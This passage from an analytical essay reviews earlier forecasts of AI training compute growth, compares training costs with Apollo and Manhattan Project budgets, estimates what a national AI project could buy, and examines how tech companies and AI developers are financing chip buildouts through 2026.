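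They thought that chips might run out before money did. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips a year were going into data centres, and that each would last three years. If the growth trend continued, a single training run in December 2025 would need all of those chips for their full three years. Having ten times as many chips would delay that point by only a year. The 35 million figure is almost certainly too high, because they assumed that data centres' 37% share of Nvidia's revenue was also their share of the chips it sold, and data-centre chips cost much more than gaming ones. They also cited experts who doubted that developers could spread a model like GPT-3 over many more chips than they already had.

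They concluded from this that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest and might already have broken. Their own numbers support the second possibility. In 2020, GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the roughly 20,000 on the trend line. Nvidia's researchers had estimated that training a model with a trillion connections would take 42,000 petaflop/s-days. If a developer had released one in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the trend.

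Lohn and Musser also write that GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which suggests a more accurate growth rate. The two models were about seven and a half years apart, so compute doubled roughly every 4.8 months, or grew nearly sixfold a year. At that rate, with constant prices and Lohn and Musser's estimate of $1.65 million for GPT-3, the largest run would cost as much as US GDP around the end of 2029. This modest correction to the growth rate moves the date by three and a half years, compared with 11 months when price-performance was assumed to double every two years.

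### What Apollo and the Manhattan Project cost

The Apollo figure in that forecast is wrong. Lohn and Musser give the programme's annual cost as 2.2% of GDP, or about $450 billion today. In their source, the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), 2.2% is Apollo's share of *federal spending* in its peak year, 1966. Its share of GDP was 0.4%. The mistake overstates Apollo's cost more than fivefold, but correcting it only moves the date when training costs pass Apollo's from October 2024 to about February 2024, because the date depends on the logarithm of the cost.

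Other published figures for Apollo differ because some count all of NASA. In the 1966 fiscal year, NASA had $4.5 billion, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo, according to the Congressional Research Service. Carey divided the $4.5 billion by a GDP of $815 billion to get about 0.5%. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) put NASA's peak share of GDP during Apollo at around 0.8%.

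The gap between 0.5% and 0.8% probably arises because sources give different figures for NASA funding. *Launching New Technologies and Social Programs*, from the US government's statisticians in the Survey of Current Business, gives a 1966 NASA budget of $5 billion, two-thirds of it for human spaceflight. lovemoney's *What NASA really costs the US government and how that has changed* (2022), a weaker source, gives peak spending of $5.9 billion, which would be 0.7% of the GDP that Carey used. Part of the difference may be because an agency can spend more or less in a year than Congress grants it for that year.

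The Manhattan Project figures differ mainly because Carey's covers several years of spending and the others cover one. Carey's 1% comes from a 2017 report by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center, which compares the project's three-year cost of $2 billion with GDP in 1945 alone. The Congressional Research Service, like Berg and Ho, puts spending in the project's most expensive year at 0.4% of GDP.

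| Figure | Used by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1% of GDP | Carey | Three years of spending, divided by one year's GDP |
| Manhattan Project, 0.4% | Congressional Research Service, Berg and Ho | Peak year |
| Apollo, 0.4% | Congressional Research Service | Apollo alone, peak year |
| Apollo, 0.5% | Carey | All of NASA in 1966, at $4.5 billion |
| Apollo, 0.8% | Berg and Ho | All of NASA, peak year |
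| Apollo, 2.2% | Lohn and Musser | Share of federal spending, mislabelled as share of GDP |

The Congressional Research Service gives 1946 as the year Manhattan Project spending peaked, but Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which draws on the same official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, gives 1944. The percentages for the peak year are probably right, but the 1946 date is probably wrong. If 1% of federal spending equalled 0.4% of GDP, the government was spending about 40% of GDP, which fits the height of the war. By 1946 federal spending had fallen to about a quarter of GDP.

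The figure to use for the peak year of either programme is 0.4% of GDP, which was about $80 billion in 2018. If Carey had used that instead of $200 billion, Carey would have projected that the government's money would run out five or six months sooner.

The whole programmes cost much more than their peak years. Brookings puts the Manhattan Project at $1.89 billion to the end of 1945, and the Congressional Research Service puts it at $2.2 billion to the end of 1946. Apollo cost $19.4 billion over 14 fiscal years. Casey Dreier's wider count of the lunar effort for the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, comes to $28.0 billion, including the earlier Gemini flights. The same share of the economy in 2020 would have been about $717 billion, or roughly 3.5% of a year's GDP. A total like this is a fairer comparison for a stock of chips that a government builds up over several years, while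 the 0.4% figure is better compared with a yearly budget.

### The same sum with a six-month doubling

Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022) repeated Carey's calculation with a slower growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues had just found that training compute doubled about every six months. The paper estimated, for three cases, how long that could last before growth fell back to something like Moore's law, which it took to be a doubling every 20 months.

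| Case | Price of computing falls tenfold in | Years to $200 billion | Extra years from specialised chips | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 12 years | 8.3 | – | about 8 | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | 9.4 | about 3 | about 12 | 20% |
| Optimistic | 4 years | 12.2 | about 6 | about 18 | 5% |

The third column uses Carey's $10 million starting cost and $200 billion ceiling, and its totals are close to the projection's. Most of the extra time therefore comes from the slower growth rate. The pessimistic case has the same 12-year price trend as Carey's slow case, and lengthening the doubling time alone extends the corrected result from 4.5 to 8.3 years.

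The trend would continue until about 2034 in the middle case and 2040 in the optimistic case, but together these cases have only a quarter of the weight. The forecasters guessed that the fast growth would end around 2030, which is much closer to the pessimistic case.

Epoch AI then simulated 10,000 paths for training compute, drawing a different growth rate and end date each time. Growth slows gradually in each path, and under the formula used, compute is still doubling about every ten months on the date when the fast trend nominally ends. For the largest run of 2025, the central result was 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. For 2030 it was 4.7 × 10^28, with a much wider range of 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^29. Epoch AI called these results projections rather than predictions because they only extend past trends.

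### How the forecasts turned out

The table compares the estimated 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, with the compute each trend would have reached by then. Carey, and Lohn and Musser, argued that the first two trends could not last, so a large error in those rows supports their argument. The last row shows compute growing at the pace of Moore's law after GPT-3.

| Path | Largest run in July 2025 (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
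|---|---|---|
| From AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.5 months | 1.6 × 10^31 | 32,000 times too high |
| Lohn and Musser's trend line, doubling every 3.4 months | 5 × 10^29 | 1,000 times too high |
| Epoch AI's central projection for 2025 | 7.9 × 10^25 | 6 times too low |
| From GPT-3, doubling every two years | 1.9 × 10^24 | 270 times too low |

The 3.5-month doubling certainly ended. If it had continued after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in late 2026 would have used about 5 × 10^32 FLOP, half a million times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Such a run would cost more than ten times US GDP at 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, the rate in the example run with 100,000 H100s.

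But a lack of money didn't end the trend, which was probably over before Carey's essay appeared. In the data that Sevilla and colleagues used, no training run took more compute than AlphaGo Zero's for almost four years. GPT-3, released in 2020, used less than 1/200 of the compute that a 3.5-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero would have reached by then, and it probably cost less than half of the $10 million that Carey started from. Lohn and Musser found a gap of only about fivefold because their trend line runs far below AlphaGo Zero.

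Brockman's prediction was badly wrong. Doubling every 3.5 months for five years would have multiplied compute by about 145,000, but GPT-4, the largest known model in mid-2023, had used about 130 times as much as AlphaGo Zero, based on OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero.

Spending on training runs has not come near Carey's upper bounds. The hardware in Colossus cost $7 billion, less than 4% of the government ceiling, and a training run uses up only a fraction of that. The $20 billion ceiling for companies now looks low, however. Anthropic, which didn't exist in 2018, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, although this spending covers all of the company's computing, not a single run.

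Lohn and Musser were also right that the trend could not last, and they wrote that compute would keep growing and that the trend would probably slow rather than stop abruptly. Yet a policymaker who followed their advice would have been badly prepared for the next three years. They expected progress to come from better algorithms and "more modest increases in compute", and recommended concentrating on talented researchers "rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power". But the compute used in the largest training run grew more than 1,000-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 3. Growth had slowed, but only to four- or fivefold a year. Their readers most needed an estimate of how fast compute would grow after the trend broke, and they didn't give one.

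The 2022 paper gave a good idea of how large the next models might be. It calculated that a hypothetical GPT-4 with 100 times as many connections as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days of training, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the real GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. For a model several times larger again, the paper calculated that training would take 83,000 GPUs running for a year, or about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and cost over $2 billion, which it described as well within the means of a nation-state. Three years later xAI, a private company less than two years old, released Grok 3, which used about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP and was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26.

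The 2022 projection was by far the most accurate, but it erred in the other direction, by being too low. Grok 4 used more than three times as much compute as the top of the range for 2025. A six-month doubling means fourfold growth a year, but the record grew about fivefold a year between PaLM in April 2022 and Grok 4. Over those three and a quarter years, the difference compounds to a factor of about two, which explains only part of the error. The forecasters had also assumed that growth would start to slow slightly immediately, and a smooth trend tends to fall below a model that sets a record.

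It is too early to say whether the projections were right about how long the growth would last. Compute for the largest run has grown only about 1.9× a year since Grok 3, if the very uncertain estimate for GPT-6 Astra is correct. If that is the new trend, the six-month doubling ended in 2025, about five years earlier than in the pessimistic case, and again at a cost far below the $200 billion ceiling. The projected amounts of compute could still be roughly right, because compute was above the projection when its growth slowed. If compute grows 1.9× a year from GPT-6 Astra, the largest run will reach about 10^28 FLOP in mid-2030, a quarter of the central projection but well within the projected range.

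## What a project on the scale of Apollo or the Manhattan Project could buy now

The forecasts of 2018 and 2022 treated a government's budget as the last source of money once companies could no longer pay. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a government project its top recommendation. It urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can.

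In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated how much training compute a US government project on the scale of Apollo or the Manhattan Project could produce, without recommending one or predicting that it would happen. They assumed that the government would take control of private companies' AI chips and spend the same share of GDP as one of those programmes did in its peak year. Matching the Manhattan Project's share would mean spending $122 billion a year, and matching NASA's during Apollo would mean spending $244 billion.

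### Two routes to the same number

One route starts from the budget. At $244 billion a year for three years, the largest training run would use

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 1.3 times as much computing as it did a year earlier. An H100 provides 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar at 16 bits, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. The final 2 accounts for using 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit.

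These inputs are fairly cautious. The price-performance figure implies $45,000 per H100, but Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, including servers and networking. At that price, the same budget would buy a run of about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP.

The other approach starts from the AI hardware already in the United States, which Berg and Ho valued at $99 billion after depreciation. They then extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to US buyers, which gave average spending of about $230 billion a year. The existing and newly bought hardware together would amount to 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

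| Route | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| $122 billion a year for three years | 9 million | 5.9 × 10^28 |
| $244 billion a year for three years | 17 million | 1.2 × 10^29 |
| Pooling all US chips at the end of 2027 | 27 million | 1.8 × 10^29 |

The last row fits Berg and Ho's main result of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Elsewhere they give 3 × 10^29 FLOP for the same chips, which would require about 65% utilisation instead of 40%.

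Private buyers were expected to spend the $230 billion a year in the second route anyway. That is almost the same as the Apollo-sized budget, so a government that took over these purchases would add hardly any money. It would contribute by using all the chips for one model.

Berg and Ho say the project would be about two years ahead of the trend. That estimate assumes training compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year from GPT-4 and reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029. If it grew fivefold a year, it would reach that level in late 2028, and the project would be only a year ahead.

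### The electricity would be nearer 18 gigawatts than 7

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, a little more than the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant. They conclude that power would not hold the project back. But the chips would probably need about 2.5 times as much power as they calculate.

A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. With 10% added for cooling and other overheads, 27 million chips would draw 38 gigawatts. Berg and Ho assume that newer chips do 40% more work per watt each year, which roughly halves the total to 18.5 gigawatts. They multiply this by the 40% utilisation to get 7.4 gigawatts.

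That last step assumes that a chip running at 40% of its peak arithmetic rate draws 40% of its full power. But it can draw close to full power, because most of a chip's energy goes into things other than arithmetic.

OpenAI's disclosures provide a check. Its 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 supported about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1,100 watts each. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 2,000 watts each in 2023 and 1,500 in 2024, so the figure has been falling by about a quarter a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to about 630 watts, and 27 million H100-equivalents would then need 17 gigawatts. They could run on 7.4 gigawatts only if each used no more than about 270 watts.

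Some of the proposed solutions are less workable at the higher figure of 18.5 gigawatts. Berg and Ho note that US companies plan to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, which would cover 7.4 gigawatts but less than half of 18.5. They also suggest requisitioning electricity from nearby plants to expand one of two large sites being developed, at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania. Raising the Abilene site to 7.4 gigawatts would take 2% of Texas's generating capacity, and raising it to 18.5 would take about 10%. Homer City would need 6% of Pennsylvania's capacity to reach 7.4 gigawatts and about 29% to reach 18.5.

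The project could still afford the power plants. Generating capacity of 18.5 gigawatts would cost about $20 billion, or 8% of one year's Apollo-sized budget, based on Berg and Ho's estimate of about $8 billion for 7.4 gigawatts. Building them quickly would be harder, since plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build. The government could shorten that with the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders ahead of other customers'. It could also spread the run over several sites. Berg and Ho chose a single site because it is the hardest case for the power supply.

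### What the budget would buy from January 2027

No such project has begun, so one that buys its chips over three years can no longer realistically finish by the end of 2027. Suppose the government instead spends $244 billion a year from January 2027 to December 2029. Chips will have had two more years to improve before the project starts. If price-performance improves 1.3× a year throughout, the same calculation gives 2.0 × 10^29 FLOP. At Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 1.49× a year, it gives 3.1 × 10^29 FLOP. The 100-day training run would end in April 2030.

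Those numbers are 210 to 330 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. But if the largest runs went back to growing fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra, they would reach the same size between January and April 2030 without such a project. An Apollo-sized budget spent only on new chips would therefore do little more than restore the growth rate of 2020 to early 2025. That would still be much faster than the growth since then. At 1.9× a year, the largest run would not reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP until 2035.

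Berg and Ho acknowledge that their calculation also leaves out any effect of the spending on prices. Chip factories take years to expand, so in the short run the government would mostly be spending the extra $244 billion a year on chips that other buyers wanted. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting a GPU for an hour had already risen about 30% by May 2026, probably because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much. If chip prices rose by the same proportion, the project would get 23% less compute. The government could avoid the price rise by using its legal powers to go to the front of the queue, but then private companies would get fewer chips.

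A war over Taiwan would be much worse for the project. It is one of the more likely reasons a government would start an emergency AI programme, but it could cut off the supply of chips, since TSMC makes most of the advanced ones there. The project would then have to rely on chips already in its own country.

Finally, a developer may not be able to use 200 times more compute even if it has the chips. Companies normally prepare for a larger run with a series of smaller ones, which they have to do in order, to find out what goes wrong at each scale. Berg and Ho suggest that this may be partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than OpenAI expected. OpenAI made roughly 100-fold jumps between earlier generations of GPT, but on far smaller machines.

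### Pooling chips works once

The faster option is to take over chips that companies already have. Berg and Ho seem to have underestimated how many of these the United States would have. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. If that stock grew two- to threefold in 2026, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, it would reach 40 to 60 million by the end of the year. US companies would need 45% to 68% of it to have 27 million. That share is plausible because Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total at the end of 2025, and Meta owned another tenth. The United States may therefore have as many chips now as Berg and Ho expected it to have a year from now.

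Epoch AI assumes that a chip takes three to six months to go from sale to operation, so probably only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Using every US chip for one training run would also shut down the country's AI services and all other AI research for more than three months.

A smaller pool could still support a very large training run. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had roughly 3.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In 100 days, at 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, those chips could do 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP, about 24 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chips account for about half of that, so much of the gain would come from devoting chips to a single run rather than from merging companies.

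Berg and Ho separate these two effects. If the project, like a company, gave only part of its chips to its largest run and kept the rest for experiments and users, pooling US chips would make that run four to five times as big. When training compute was growing fivefold a year, an increase of that size took ten months to a year. At 1.9× a year, it would take more than two years.

The government can make this gain only once. After that, the pool grows only as fast as new chips arrive, and the computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing about 2.5× a year. A growing budget, by contrast, can keep raising compute as long as there are more chips to buy. A constant budget of $244 billion a year would give the project one large increase in compute, which would then grow only as fast as price-performance improves.

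Private companies may capture much of the gain from pooling compute without government involvement. Anthropic and OpenAI together probably had 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. Under those assumptions, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Some consolidation has already begun, as Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's original Colossus data centre and part of its successor. A national project could pool as much compute in months as the market might by about 2030, but both would then face the same limit on chip production.

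The government would also be a smaller buyer than Berg and Ho's comparison with Apollo suggests. Epoch AI expected AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP. NASA's budget peaked at 0.8% of GDP during Apollo. The $1 trillion is worldwide, but US spending would exceed NASA's peak share of GDP if it made up more than about a quarter of that total. An Apollo-sized budget is no longer enough to outspend the companies, so to control most of the country's AI chips, the government would have to requisition them or spend several times that budget.

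### When ordinary growth would reach these budgets

Redoing Carey's 2018 calculation with current figures changes its dates. If the largest run costs $1 billion now and costs rise 3.5× a year, a single run will cost $122 billion in 3.8 years and $244 billion in 4.4 years.

The $1 billion is a round number, and the largest known run, for GPT-6 Astra, probably cost less. It used an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. At the example H100 run's 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, it would have cost about $670 million before electricity. OpenAI had mostly newer Blackwell chips by the end of 2025. If those provided twice as much computing per dollar, the run cost about $340 million.

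| Cost of the largest run now | Years to $122 billion | Years to $244 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| $670 million (H100 prices) | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| $340 million (twice the FLOP per dollar) | 4.7 | 5.2 |

If the projection starts from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, the cost of one training run would match that of a peak year of the Manhattan Project or Apollo between late 2030 and late 2031. The estimate of GPT-6 Astra's compute could be off by a factor of ten, which would make these dates 1.8 years earlier or later.

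The growth rate is again the more important assumption. If training compute keeps growing only 1.9× a year while price-performance improves 1.49×, the cost of the largest run would rise 28% a year and take more than 20 years to reach $244 billion.

These costs count only the share of the hardware that a run uses up, whereas the government's budget would have to pay for all of it. Three years of spending at $244 billion a year, less a fifth for other costs, would buy $586 billion of hardware. If the hardware lasts four years, a 100-day run uses up about $40 billion of it. To match Berg and Ho's project, private spending would therefore have to reach $40 billion a run, not $244 billion. With costs rising 3.5× a year, it would get there 3.3 to 3.8 years after GPT-6 Astra, between the end of 2029 and the middle of 2030. Comparing amounts of compute gave a similar date.

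### What the US government has done so far

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. Officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy leads the work, which is meant to speed up science with AI.

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. Even if the government spent the $5 billion in one year, it would be 0.02% of GDP, compared with 0.4% for the Manhattan Project at its peak. It is also less than the $7 billion cost of the hardware in Colossus. Only some of it will pay for computing, because the commitments include research grants, scientific datasets and the use of laboratories.

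The government is spreading the funds widely. In the first round, the Department of Energy chose 278 projects for a total of about $293 million. The largest award, for work on AI and nuclear energy, provides $60 million over three years, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). Other projects cover topics such as childhood cancer, the electricity grid and new materials. The projects share a computing platform, but each will train or run its own models.

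Companies have promised roughly half as much as the government. Eleven of them committed $2.4 billion in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. They are contributing AI tools and credits for computing time, so they keep their chips and decide what else to run on them.

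But both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). A draft Senate bill would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work in the 2027 fiscal year, less than 0.5% of the $122 billion in Berg and Ho's smaller budget. Congress had not passed a final version by late November. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding". He has also been vocal about a gap in the government's own AI supercomputing capacity, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

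The Department of Energy plans one machine large enough to train a leading model. Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. A smaller system, Equinox, will have 10,000. In a single 100-day training run at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, Solstice could do about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is slightly less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra and less than 0.5% of the computation that Berg and Ho's project would make possible.

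However, Solstice is "still in early stages of development", according to *Genesis Mission*, a page from ALCF, the Argonne computing centre that will host it. The department intends Solstice for scientific research, so a single model is unlikely to be trained on the whole machine for 100 days. Companies will probably have much larger machines by the time it opens.

The White House has also brought the leading AI companies together, but to agree on safety practices. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary pact on internal controls and auditing. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists four sets of safety practices, none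 of which involves sharing chips or training a model together. The signatories agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which implies that they will go on building separately.

The administration's industrial policy also favours many companies over one project. The administration plans to name more than two dozen AI businesses, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, as "national champions" and help them sell abroad (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*). Neither this plan nor the accord nor the Genesis Mission would pool the country's chips for a single training run.

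## Whether private money can keep compute growing

No government project is in sight, so growth in training compute depends on what companies can afford. Until this year, the largest buyers of AI chips paid for them mostly with cash from their other businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, but their spending now exceeds that cash.

### Spending has overtaken cash flow

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use, largely from these companies.

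The four biggest spenders, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, put just over $210 billion into capital expenditure in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier and an annual rate of about $840 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Adding Oracle, the smaller cloud companies and other buyers brings the total close to the $1 trillion a year that Epoch AI expected for AI. Some of the four companies' spending is not for AI, though. About a third of Amazon's, for example, was outside its cloud division. Forecasters have kept underestimating these sums. Wall Street's average forecast for AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (TNW, 2026).

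Epoch AI compared the five companies' capital expenditure with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. From mid-2023 to early 2026, capital expenditure grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter. Free cash flow, the difference between them, would then turn negative.

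| Company | Capital expenditure, Q3 2026 | Company's forecast for 2026 | Projected crossing | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | mid-2026 | negative |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | Q1 2027 | –$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | Q3 2028 | positive |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | Q3 2027 | negative |

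The crossing seems to have come on schedule. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months fell from $150.6 billion to $62.4 billion in one quarter, so free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 must have been about $88 billion lower than in the third quarter of 2025. The four had averaged about $52 billion a quarter in the year to September 2025, so the latest quarter's combined figure was almost certainly negative. Google crossed two quarters ahead of its trend line, and Meta a year ahead. But a single quarter can mislead, and Google's included a European Commission fine and the cost of inventory for the TPU systems it sells.

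These companies can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a server over its working life, which Google puts at six years. Most of this year's spending has therefore yet to count against profits. But the companies have to pay for the servers now, and they must cover any shortfall in cash from their operations with savings or with money from lenders or shareholders.

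The four companies plan to spend more in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Google expects its capital expenditure to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. That would be about 37% more than the $720 billion to $740 billion they expect to spend in 2026. To keep growing 70% a year, they would have to spend about $1.24 trillion.

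Investors reacted very differently to each company's third-quarter results. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell almost 13% in a day, the worst in its history, though slower growth in search advertising was a large part of the reason. Amazon fell about 7%. Microsoft rose about 4% after its cloud business grew 48%. It had also cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, because suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity and not because it lacked money.

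### How long borrowing can fill the gap

AI-related borrowers worldwide issued $599 billion of debt between January and late November 2026, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). The US Federal Reserve's total had passed $680 billion by October, up from $130 billion in all of 2023. The totals differ because they cover different kinds of deal, as EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains. The Federal Reserve also found that AI borrowers' share of investment-grade bonds (the safer kind) from non-financial companies rose from under 6% in 2023 to about 31% in 2026, according to a summary of its report in 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026).

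To estimate roughly how long this could continue, suppose capital expenditure and operating cash flow were both running at $840 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and each then stays on its trend.

| Third quarter of | Capital expenditure, annual rate | Operating cash flow, annual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.84 trillion | $0.84 trillion | – |
| 2027 | $1.4 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
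| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.1 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The 2027 gap is smaller than the amount AI borrowers have already raised this year. The 2028 gap is about as large as this year's entire market for non-financial investment-grade bonds, if the $368 billion EconoTimes reports for AI's share is 31% of that market. Borrowing could therefore keep capital expenditure growing 70% a year for one more year fairly easily, and for a second year with difficulty. A third year would require much faster growth in cash flow or a bond market several times its present size.

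Analysts seem to expect the companies to slow their spending before then. 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026) reports a forecast that the large cloud companies' free cash flow will bottom out at minus $200 billion in 2027 and recover as capital expenditure slows. Their debts aren't heavy yet. Since late 2024 they have added $365 billion of debt, while their annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have grown by $323 billion.

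These companies can also sell shares, as Alphabet did when it raised $85 billion, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. In one week around the start of November, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle disclosed plans to raise more than $131 billion in debt and shares, including an $80 billion credit line for Amazon, according to ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026). Matt Brill, who manages bond investments at Invesco, thinks that credit may now determine how fast the whole buildout proceeds (*Who pays for the AI revolution?*, 2026). As a lender, he has an interest in this view, but the table above is consistent with it.

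The companies have promised far more than they have borrowed. The Federal Reserve counts more than $1 trillion in leases that have yet to begin and more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contracts. These commitments have grown faster than debt at the seven companies the Fed examined, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google alone has agreed to $924 billion of future purchases. These commitments make it more likely that the chips and buildings planned for the next few years will get built, but they also leave the companies less room to borrow if AI earns less than they hope.

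Losses would spread well beyond the technology industry. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the companies and funds involved. The Federal Reserve compares the buildout to the telecoms boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when companies laid far more cable than customers were ready to pay for.

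### Lending against Anthropic's future revenue

Developers like Anthropic have no advertising or shopping business to draw on, so lending to them takes more confidence. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how one large project was financed. In November 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, it announced plans for $50 billion of American computing infrastructure. Investors have since committed to lend nearly that much.

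About $34.5 billion of the total is for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments go towards repaying the debt and its interest. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the chips. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, has also guaranteed $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum loss of $29 billion.

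Lenders accept a lower interest rate on the guaranteed debt. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also last in line for repayment. Google has made a similar guarantee for the data centres for Anthropic's chips. Five projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build them, and Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack, which will rent the buildings and supply them to Anthropic, stops paying.

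Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' compute, which is convincing for the next year or two. Lenders accepted some direct exposure to Anthropic even before its revenue rose sharply in 2026, and it is now a much safer borrower.

It is less clear that the arrangement can grow much larger. Broadcom guarantees 87% of the chip debt, and it and its partners hope to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028. That would cost about $760 billion at the $38 billion per gigawatt given in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Guarantees in the same proportion could exceed $500 billion, though they would shrink as developers paid off their leases. Google, the other guarantor, is now spending more cash than it brings in. The Bank of England has warned that large companies can be investors, customers and suppliers in the same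 chain of deals, which makes it hard to tell who would bear the losses.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Josh You of Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that developers can't keep growing as they have, even with willing lenders. His argument has four steps.

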